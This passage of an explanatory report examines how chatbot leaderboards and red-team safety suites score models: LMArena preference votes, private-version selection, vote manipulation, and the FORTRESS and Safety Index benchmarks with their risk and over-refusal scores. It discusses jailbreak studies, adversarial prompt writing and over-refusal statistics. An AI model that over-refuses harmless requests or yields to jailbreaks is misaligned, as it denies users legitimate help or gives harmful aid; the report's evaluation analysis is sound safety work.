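| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, ranked first in clinicians' preferences and had the highest rate of harmlessness failures. DeepSeek-Chat ranked third and had the lowest failure rate. Their preference scores imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over DeepSeek-Chat about 60% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for clinical safety.

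### Does the ranking really ignore safety?

The data support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. The correlation between the twelve models' ranking by preference and their ranking from fewest to most harmlessness failures is about 0.06, which is practically no relationship. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings match, and −1 would mean that they are opposite. Using accuracy failures instead gives about 0.08.

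The paper's chart of preference against harmlessness failures, however, shows a rank correlation of −0.64 and an ordinary correlation of −0.61. The sign depends on whether higher numbers mean more popular or less popular models, but the size doesn't. If higher numbers mean greater popularity, the table gives about −0.06 for both. The chart's values are roughly ten times as large, so someone may have misplaced a decimal point. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the discrepancy, because no position in the two rankings would move the table's correlation below about −0.16.

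A correlation across only twelve models is also very uncertain. Treating them as a sample of the models one might have tested gives a plausible range of about −0.5 to 0.6. Leaving out GPT-OSS alone raises the correlation from 0.06 to 0.38, which would suggest that clinicians tend to prefer safer models.

A bigger problem, which Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models were tested on different cases. Specialties picked the models relevant to their work, and models that can read images got more of the difficult image cases. On electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's rhythm, 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. All five models tested on electrocardiograms have accuracy failure rates above 26%, and none of the other seven exceeds 19%.

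Differences in cases could explain even the gap between the failure rates of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Chat, although neither was tested on heart traces. Across all models, 1.4% of answers in reproductive health and 31.2% of those in pathology failed on harmlessness. A model with these failure rates would score 5% overall if 12% of its cases came from pathology and the rest from reproductive health. If 56% came from pathology, the same model would score 18%. There's no evidence that the cases were divided this way, but the example shows why the two models' failure rates aren't directly comparable. This problem affects the preference scores less, because both models in each vote answer the same case.

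Some of the paper's other claims don't match its table. Elhassan and colleagues write that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. None of the twelve models had a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, in ninth place, had one for accuracy. In their conclusion, they contrast the top model's 18.0% failure rate with the 7.2% rate of "a more conservative model", but that model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second on preference.

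The researchers also have a stake in the field. Four of the five helped develop the method for building medical models described in *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026), and a Meditron model was among those rated. It did not do well, though, coming tenth on preference and failing on harmlessness more than twice as often as the plain version of Llama 3.3.

A high preference rank doesn't guarantee a low failure rate, as GPT-OSS clearly shows in these data. The table doesn't show that popular models are more dangerous, or that GPT-OSS would fail more often than DeepSeek-Chat on the same cases.

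### What individual clinicians did

Comparing the two answers within each vote avoids the problem of different cases, because the same clinician judged both answers to the same question. Elhassan and colleagues had the necessary scores for 5,168 comparisons. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more harmless in 54% of these comparisons and the less harmless one in 4.0%. The two answers had the same harmlessness score in the other 42%.

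When clinicians saw a difference in harmlessness, they voted for the safer answer about 93% of the time. When they saw a difference in accuracy, they voted for the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. Both figures are much higher than "poor proxy" suggests, but they may be inflated because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything.

Ties on safety matter more than the contradictions. When two answers seem equally safe, voters choose on other grounds, and in 19.8% of comparisons the preferred answer had no advantage on any safety-related criterion. The winner's rating rises even when both answers are equally harmful.

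To find out what decided the votes, Elhassan and colleagues built statistical models that predicted each vote from differences between the answers. They measured the fit on a scale where 0 means no better than a coin toss and 1 means perfect prediction. A model using only harmlessness and accuracy scores reached 0.551, and one using length, clarity and completeness reached 0.588. A model using refusals and advice to seek further care reached only 0.0002. Combining all of these factors gave 0.731.

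The paper converts these results into shares of 48.3% for safety and 51.6% for "surface" features. But the two groups overlap heavily, since their separate fits of 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than the combined 0.731. Adding the safety scores to a model of the surface features improves the fit by about 0.14, while doing the reverse improves it by 0.18. Completeness also isn't obviously a surface feature, since an answer that fails to mention a dangerous drug interaction is both incomplete and unsafe.

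Refusals made up only about 1.5% to 5% of answers, depending on how the researchers divided the data, so they could hardly have decided many votes. The near-zero result for refusals is therefore not evidence that clinicians tolerate them.

Length is more worrying. As on Arena, winning answers were longer on average than losing ones, but the paper reports harmlessness failures in 49.7% of long answers and 22.6% of short ones. These rates can't come from the same set of ratings as the table of models, where no model's failure rate exceeds 18.0%, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Long answers may also fail more often because harder cases tend to get longer answers. But if the pattern is real, a preference for long answers would sometimes lead even experts to choose worse advice.

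### Getting a safety signal back

A defender of preference votes can reply that many refusals deserve to lose. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. The tool misses some dangerous requests, but a voter who marks down a chatbot for refusing to write a joke is usually right. Suppose the same 70% share applies to the chatbot that refused 5% of prompts. If it stopped refusing the unflagged ones, it would refuse 1.5% of prompts and its penalty would shrink from 14 points to about 4, so most of the original penalty would have been fair.

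The remaining 4 points are still a penalty for doing the right thing. Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct such errors by using the clinicians' scores to overrule their votes. If a clinician preferred answer A but scored answer B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers counted the vote for B. When they recalculated the ratings, several more cautious models moved up, and some persuasive but weaker ones moved down.

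This correction would switch at most about 6% of the votes with full scores, because clinicians contradicted their own harmlessness scores in 4.0% of comparisons and their accuracy scores in 2.1%. That can easily reorder models with close ratings, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma 27B. The correction does nothing when both answers are equally harmful. It can also overrule a sensible vote, because a clinician may have preferred the more accurate answer even though the other was slightly less harmful. A hospital would learn more from the failure rates of models tested on the same cases than from the corrected ranking.

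Another option is to ask a different question, as Anthropic did with its crowdworkers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes instructions for model graders that compare two answers to a dangerous request. The graders should treat refusal as the correct response, penalise any usable harmful instructions and favour brevity, whereas Arena's voters prefer longer refusals. But somebody has to decide beforehand that the request is dangerous, or the graders would reward over-refusal. Human voters might also struggle with such a question, given how little the participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* considered the user's intent when they judged whether an answer was ethical.

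An evaluator would also need to change the prompts, because changing the question voters are asked doesn't make dangerous answers more frequent. If the chatbot that gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand fails only on the riskiest 1% of prompts, it fails on 10% of those. If people voted only on those prompts and the safer answer always won, the chatbot's rating would drop by about 35 points instead of 0.35, and detecting the difference would take roughly 400 votes instead of 3.8 million. With Arena's usual question, the same change of prompts could backfire, because a rival that refused all the risky requests might lose most of its votes.

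## Which models and votes are counted

Even if every voter judged safety perfectly, a rating would depend on which models developers submit and which votes Arena counts. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a chatbot in Arena under code names. Different people vote on each version, so the ten scores differ by luck alone. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the public sees an inflated number. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the results people see are not a fair sample of the possible results.

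### Private testing before a release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers test unreleased models on Arena. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena leaves private models out of the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. This method may misattribute a few models, because chatbots don't always answer that question consistently.

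Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta, all in March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They counted ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Arena gave developers their private results and let them withdraw any version, so a developer could publish only its best score. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained.

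Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on Arena. The paper discloses that they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

LMArena, which runs the site, denied favouring some developers. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any developer could test as many versions as the system had room for, under rules published in March 2024. It also says that LMArena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several versions, so a small lab could easily have missed this in the earlier rules. How far private testing can inflate a score matters more to a buyer than whether LMArena favoured some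 developers.

### The best of several equal models

If all the versions are equally good and their scores vary by chance in a normal distribution, each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. The chance that ten independent scores all fall below that level is 0.933^10, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest of ten scores is at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. On average, the highest score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations with ten versions and by 2.0 with 27.

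The standard deviation falls as the number of votes rises. Against evenly matched opponents, it is about 11 rating points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a public score, and about 6 points after 3,464 votes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives 3,464 as the median number of votes at launch.

| Equal versions tested | Excess in standard deviations | Excess after 1,000 votes each | Excess after 3,464 votes each |
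|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 9 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 13 points |

Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, although their figures conflict. Their summary of results gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the detailed description gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation gives a similar 14 points for that case. Luck alone would add 100 points to the best of ten versions only if each had about 30 votes.

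LMArena is therefore right about the rough size of the effect, but 11 points can still matter, because at most 13 points separated fourth place from ninth in the July 2025 ranking. Messing estimated gains of 32 to 56 points from 27 versions, depending on the evaluation setup, but those figures come from a sample of only 4,676 matches.

The inflation also shrinks as people keep voting. If the luckiest of 27 versions is rated 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 7 points, and 10,000 new votes reduce it to 2.

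Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by entering the same small model, Aya Vision 8B, under two names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. With intervals this wide, two identical entries should differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that publishes only the better score benefits from this noise.

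Fixed tests have the same problem. Suppose ten versions of a chatbot would each give harmful answers to 10% of all the adversarial prompts a tester might choose, and the developer tries them on a suite of 400. If their results were independent, the best version would show a failure rate of about 7.7%. In practice, related models tend to fail on the same prompts, so the best result falls less far below 10%. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports a median correlation of about 0.7 between related models' scores on capability tests, across 12 model families. With that correlation, the best of the ten would show a failure rate of about 8.7%.

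Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed tests, was better than the one ranked just below it. They found that 391 lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden versions. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose 13 times during 2025. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), seven of those rises were smaller than the amount by which luck has probably inflated the current leaders' scores. Halving that inflation requires about four times as many test items.

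### Choosing the version voters like most

Developers rarely test identical models. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version.

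LMArena regards this as a benefit of private testing, because it helps developers find their best models. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, its operators wrote that helping models fit "millions of people's preferences" was positive. Fresh votes won't remove this kind of gain, because the chosen version really is more popular. The gain is a problem for safety if that version is popular partly because it refuses less.

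Suppose a developer tests ten versions that differ only in how often they refuse. Their refusal rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. In the earlier example, refusing 5% of prompts lowered the score by 14 points, so under the same assumptions each extra percentage point of refusals lowers it by nearly 3. If every version gets 3,464 votes, the top scorer will beat the average by about 12 points. Slightly more than half of that lead is luck. The rest comes from refusing fewer prompts, about 2.9% on average instead of 5%. With 27 versions to choose from, the top scorer will refuse about 2.3%.

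Users are better off without needless refusals, and Pasch's data suggest that many of the missing refusals would probably be needless. But the rating hardly distinguishes a chatbot that has stopped refusing jokes from one that has stopped refusing dangerous requests. A careful developer could first discard every version that fails a red-team suite, but if caution loses votes, voters would still tend to choose a version that had only just passed.

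This is an inference from how people vote. Singh and colleagues didn't measure refusals or guardrails in any of the private versions, so their study can't show whether private testing has made a released chatbot less safe.

### Who gets the votes and prompts

Developers can also train on what Arena's visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google's 19.2%. One reason is that Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the peak for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

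LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave their share as 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "open". Singh and colleagues report 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, a total of 38.6%.

Arena's policy as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that the rating calculation reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. But a model with a tenth as many votes as another has a confidence interval about three times as wide. Buyers therefore learn less about small developers' models, which get fewer votes.

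Access to the prompts is valuable because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To see how much a developer could gain, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data scored slightly lower than the one with none.

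LMArena objected that this experiment used no human votes. Instead, GPT-4o judged the models' responses to Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site. Singh and colleagues point out that rankings on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, but that correlation might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. In Pasch's data, GPT-4o also judged refusals much more favorably than Arena's users did, so this experiment is poorly suited to showing whether training on Arena data makes a model refuse less.

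### The version rated and the version released

A developer can also have one version rated and release another. In April 2025, the Arena score for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick belonged to a different version from the one released, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the rated version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the released version to the site and said it would update its rules.

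The published score was based on votes for a model that buyers couldn't get. The risk of misleading buyers is greater for guardrails than for most other qualities, because customising a model for voters could mean making it refuse less. Arena did not mention refusals in its statement, and the experimental version might have differed only in tone. Either way, a red-team test of that version would not have shown how well the released one was protected.

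Arena has since changed several of its rules, though developers can still choose which private version to release.

| Practice | Before the dispute | Policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing several private versions | Allowed, but not stated explicitly | Explicitly allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Scores of versions that stay private | Only the developer saw them | Only the developer sees them |
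| First public score after private testing | Appeared after 2,000 votes, including votes from before the release | Appears after at least 1,000 votes, marked preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive |
| Retired models | Official list incomplete | Public list of all models retired from battles |

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tested and to limit how many each developer could test at once, for example to three. Arena adopted neither proposal. In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the resulting score provisional until there were 2,000 fresh votes. The label now covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove it.

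Arena now also offers early access to models shortly before their official release. Developers who use this option must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it differs. This would address a case like Llama 4 if the developer used the option. The written confirmation covers the model, but not necessarily every filter in a customer's own installation. In April 2026, Arena still let developers choose the standing instructions for their public models, but this is no longer in the October policy.

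### Models that leave the site

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

Retiring a model can distort a ranking if visitors' requests change over time. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, four models competed on two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but 20% on the second. Visitors gradually moved from the first kind to the second. When D left halfway through, its record consisted mostly of the tasks it was bad at, and the final order of all four models differed from the order when D stayed.

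Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used real votes to test how missing models affect rankings. From a public set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, they deleted every vote that involved the most influential model, 6.2% of the total. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by ten positions. Deleting a model's votes removes more data than retiring the model does, because Arena can keep using a retired model's old votes.

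Retiring models from a leaderboard also limits safety comparisons between old and new models. Visitors never tried the jailbreaks of 2026 on a chatbot that was retired in 2024, so its rating can't reflect how it would have responded to them. To find out whether protections have improved, a tester would have to run the same attacks on both models.

### How few votes can decide first place

Arena also changes which votes count after people have cast them. In July 2026, for example, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores in four specialised rankings using only votes from 1 July onward, without giving a reason in its changelog. Dropping votes can be reasonable, but it raises the question of how much a ranking depends on any small group of votes.

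Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, developed a way to check whether removing a few votes can change a leaderboard's top rankings. Testing every possible group of votes would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models. It then removes the votes that contribute most and recalculates the scores to see whether the models have changed places. In two Arena datasets, one with human voters and one with language models as judges, removing as little as 0.02% of the votes changed which model came first.

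Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed the leader in the set of 57,477 votes by removing five votes, reversing three, or adding nine. The most influential votes tend to be upsets, in which a weak model beats a strong one, because the rating formula gives these results the lowest probability.

These are worst cases because the researchers searched for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed votes at random, the ranking barely changed. The worst-case result mainly shows how close the race was. The average model in that set took part in about 1,800 battles. Removing five votes typically shifts such a model's score by a point or two, while the ordinary sampling error is about 8 points. The race was therefore already a tie according to the confidence intervals.

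Reversing a 100-point lead between two such models, however, would take hundreds of carefully chosen votes, and picking the luckiest of 27 equal versions couldn't produce a lead that large. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to move far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average.

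Rankings based on experts' votes may also be less sensitive to the removal of a few votes. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset with expert voters and carefully written prompts, Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the prompts, although a wider gap between the top models would have the same effect.

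A hospital that buys the first-place chatbot may therefore be letting a handful of strangers choose between two equally popular products. If the chatbot has a 100-point lead, the hospital can be confident that Arena's voters prefer it. That lead could still come partly from refusing fewer requests, and a lead gained that way would be just as hard to overturn.

### Votes cast to move the ranking

People can also cast votes to change the ranking. The voting is blind, but a manipulator can learn to recognise a model from its answers and vote for it whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, estimated in a simulation without the site's defences that about a thousand targeted votes could shift a model's position. Huang and colleagues cite another study from the same year, in which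 a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the ranking.

Better targeting lets a manipulator change a ranking with fewer interventions. Oyarhoseini and colleagues simulated attempts to push a chosen competitor into or out of a top group, using seven datasets that included basketball and tennis results as well as votes on chatbots. Their method needed about 74 interventions on average, compared with 92 for an earlier one. With both methods, the manipulator could choose the result of each comparison, which is easier in a simulation than on a live site.

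Arena limits votes from any one internet address, uses tests to keep out bots and runs software to identify suspicious voters. The simulated figures are therefore a poor guide to what an attack would require today. Singh and colleagues point to a remaining weakness. Arena tells developers when the test of a private model begins and under which code name, so a dishonest developer would know which model to look for.

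Someone who manipulated a leaderboard could raise a chatbot's rank without changing its guardrails. That would further weaken any claim that the chatbot is safe because it ranks highly, but it would not affect the chatbot's separate red-team results.

### Close relatives and Luce's axiom

Arena's ratings are also based on the assumption that one score per model is enough to predict every contest. This assumption is related to *Luce's axiom*, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

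In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. If the odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, the commuter should choose each of the three a third of the time. In reality, the commuter would probably still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The odds of choosing the car over the red bus would then rise from 1:1 to 2:1, because the blue bus would replace only trips on the red one.

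Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can't test the axiom directly, but they can test the rule it implies, that odds multiply along a chain of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They suspected that it would fail for closely related models. When two answers are nearly the same, voters can only compare the few details that differ, so even a small advantage may decide the vote.

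The votes fit this prediction. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 battles between them that didn't end in a tie, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. In rating points, the actual gap was about 105 and the implied gap about 73. Across the whole dataset, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the ratings predicted for votes between versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes of one model, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%.

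Related models tied more often than unrelated ones, and including ties in the calculation lowered the factor for versions of the same model to about 1.2. A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, but with wide margins of error.

To test the axiom itself, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among three answers. When they pooled all the prompts, adding an answer closely related to an existing one took votes mainly from the existing one. When they compared choices within each prompt, the average effect was smaller and could have been zero. Part of the pooled effect may have arisen because related models do well on the same prompts.

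The leaderboard changed little when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships. The average model in the main dataset moved by about 2 points and none moved by more than 8, because 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. The rule's failure is therefore a weak reason to distrust a comparison between two companies' chatbots.

Which votes are counted matters more to a developer who has changed a chatbot's guardrails and wants to know how users will react. The old and new versions may answer most prompts almost identically and differ mainly in what they refuse, so refusals could decide many of the votes between them. Scores based largely on battles with other models would then understate how strongly voters prefer one version. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between two versions would measure the win rate to within roughly three percentage points,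 and that more votes would further reduce the error. With votes against other models, an error of about 2.5 points would remain however many the developer collected.

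## How a fixed red-team suite produces a score, and how the score ages

A vote-based rating depends on who visits the site and what they ask. A fixed red-team suite avoids this by giving every model the same prompts. Its makers still decide which harms to include, who writes the prompts, how to run each model, what counts as a harmful answer, and how to combine hundreds of individual results into a score. Changing any of these decisions can move a chatbot up or down a ranking even if its guardrails stay the same.

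### Choosing harms and writing prompts

Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) built the *FORTRESS* suite at the data company Scale AI. They drew its harms from American law and international conventions and grouped them into three domains: weapons of mass destruction and explosives; political violence and terrorism; and crime and fraud. They left out hacking, partly because they saw no objective threshold at which an automated grader could call an answer dangerous, so a good FORTRESS score is no evidence of how safely a chatbot handles hacking requests.

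Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* describes an earlier Scale leaderboard that used different criteria for which answers counted against a model. Graders sorted answers to 1,000 prompts into "not harmful", "low harm" and "high harm", and only high harm affected the ranking. Hate speech could count as high harm, but conspiracy theories never did. Scale conceded that companies would disagree about such criteria, since a companion app might reasonably write things that a general assistant shouldn't.

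To build FORTRESS, experienced red-teamers spent about four weeks in March and April 2025 attacking leading models, then wrote single-message prompts based on what they had learned. An independent expert reviewed each prompt. Scale AI's *Fortress*, the suite's leaderboard page, gives a total of over 1,010 prompts, of which Scale has published 500.

Prompts written against real models are harder, but they can make the suite unfair. If a red-teamer keeps the prompts that worked on one company's model, the suite will test for more of that model's weaknesses than of its rivals'. Knight and colleagues therefore divided the work about equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. For the older suite, the red-teamers wrote 91.5% of the prompts without targeting any model, which is fairer but may leave out the most effective attacks.

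Knight and colleagues also tested five open models that the red-teamers hadn't used to develop prompts. These models' risk scores ranged from about 23 to 78 out of 100, much like those of the other models, which the researchers take as a sign of little bias. The similarity makes a large bias unlikely, but a bias of a few points is still possible because nobody knows how these models would have scored on prompts written without a target model.

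The prompts also have to ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using dating apps in the adult-content category of one jailbreak study's 160 supposedly forbidden prompts. The jailbreak study had reported success rates of 80–94% in categories like this one for prompts sent without any jailbreak. A chatbot that answers such questions is working properly, so the high rates show a fault in the test.

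### Marking the answers

Early suites often had a program search each answer for words like "sorry", which fails when a chatbot apologises and then helps anyway. FORTRESS instead has a rubric for each adversarial prompt, made up of four to seven yes-or-no questions written by experts. For the bookshop chatbot, the questions might include whether the answer names the murderer and whether it rules out every other suspect. The FORTRESS questions are about specific, usable help beyond what someone could easily find elsewhere.

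Three language models (o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) answer each question, and the majority decides. If the majority answer is yes for two of five questions, the chatbot's response gets a harm score of 40. The chatbot's *risk score* is its average harm score over all prompts.

A risk score of 20 is therefore different from an attack success rate of 20%. The chatbot might have given full help on a fifth of the prompts, or a little help on all of them. The rubric also gives each question equal weight, although one missing detail may make a dangerous plan useless and another may hardly matter.

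Every adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. The counterpart of a prompt about a 1950 robbery in Boston, for example, simply asks for an account of what happened. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, checks whether the chatbot refused, and the share of harmless prompts refused is the *over-refusal score*. These are some of the results on Scale's leaderboard, where lower is better in both columns:

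| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

The second column shows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses about one harmless question in five on these topics. Without that column, the model would look like the best of the six. The older Scale leaderboard ranked models only by their number of high-harm answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would have come first.

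A model's average score can also understate how much help is available to someone who can choose between chatbots. For each prompt, Knight and colleagues took the highest harm score among their 26 models, and these scores averaged 89. The worst single model, DeepSeek R1, scored 78 on the same public prompts. One developer's safer model therefore does little to stop someone who is willing to switch to another.

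### Combining risk and over-refusal

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index, which provides the single number many buyers want. The company, better known for ranking models by capability, combined a new test with its own versions of four public ones: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA, which concerns over-refusal. The new test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques.

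The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as those involving child safety or weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias, manipulation and other topics where people disagree about the right answer. This makes the grading less contentious, but a hospital can't use the score to judge whether a chatbot gives manipulative or biased answers. Artificial Analysis developed the index's list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and other companies supported the work. Some of these companies build models, so they have an interest in which risks the list includes.

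The score is a weighted average of two rates: the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. Artificial Analysis gives refusals the greater weight because the harms are so serious. How much greater can decide which model wins. As an illustration, take Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 from the FORTRESS table, subtract each score from 100 so that higher is better, and average the results with different weights:

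| Weight on risk | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3 | A chatbot that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.0 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| 75% | 85.0 | 86.1 | 75.0 |
| 84% | 85.7 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
| 90% | 86.2 | 84.8 | 90.0 |

The two models swap ranks at a weight of about 82%. Above about 86%, a chatbot that refuses everything scores higher than both. Artificial Analysis included harmless requests to prevent this.

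A weight is easier to judge when converted into numbers of harmful answers and needless refusals. Suppose that one in ten requests on these topics is malicious and that the risk score is a failure rate. Over a thousand requests, choosing Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3 would prevent about three harmful answers and cause about 123 needless refusals. Claude is the better choice only if one harmful answer is worse than about 40 needless refusals, which is easier to accept for nerve gas than for petty fraud. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that there is no framework for trading one goal of responsible AI against another, so a buyer is better off with the two rates than with an average based on someone else's weights.

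### Open and closed models in the Safety Index

Artificial Analysis sends prompts for closed models to the developers' own services, so its results reflect any filters those services apply. It runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It does this to simulate what a motivated attacker could do, since nobody can force attackers to add a filter to a model they have downloaded.

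This comparison is sensible for a government worried about terrorists. It may even overstate the open models' safety, since an attacker who has the weights can also train away the remaining refusals. But a hospital would probably run an open model behind a filter, and the index could make that setup look much less safe than it is. The difference between an open and a closed model's score therefore reflects both the models and the filters. Outside the index, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models also did worst as autonomous agents on the Frontier Hazard Tracker.

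### How precise is a failure rate?

Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10 of 1,000 adversarial prompts. The measured rate is 1%, but a different thousand prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

If a second chatbot fails on 20 of the same prompts and the first failed on ten, the second looks twice as bad. Two equally safe chatbots tested on separate sets of prompts would differ by this much about 7% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Because both chatbots got the same prompts, a better comparison looks only at the prompts that one failed and the other passed. If the second failed on the same ten prompts as the first and on ten others, it did worse on all ten prompts where their results differed. Such a one-sided result would occur only about 0.2% of the time between equally safe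 chatbots. If they failed on entirely different prompts, the split would be 20 to 10, which would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

A buyer needs per-prompt results to do this calculation, and most headline scores come without them. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page about one of the benchmarks in HELM Safety, provides them for 81 models.

A chatbot that passes all *n* independent tests in a suite could still have a true failure rate as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that a chatbot with failure rate *p* passes every test, equal to 5% and solving for *p*.

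| Prompts passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Scores are least reliable for the smallest categories. FORTRESS has only nine public prompts on illegal weapons, and a chatbot that passed all nine could still fail on 28% of such prompts. This is the exact figure, because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for so few prompts. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that their results are less reliable for narrow categories.

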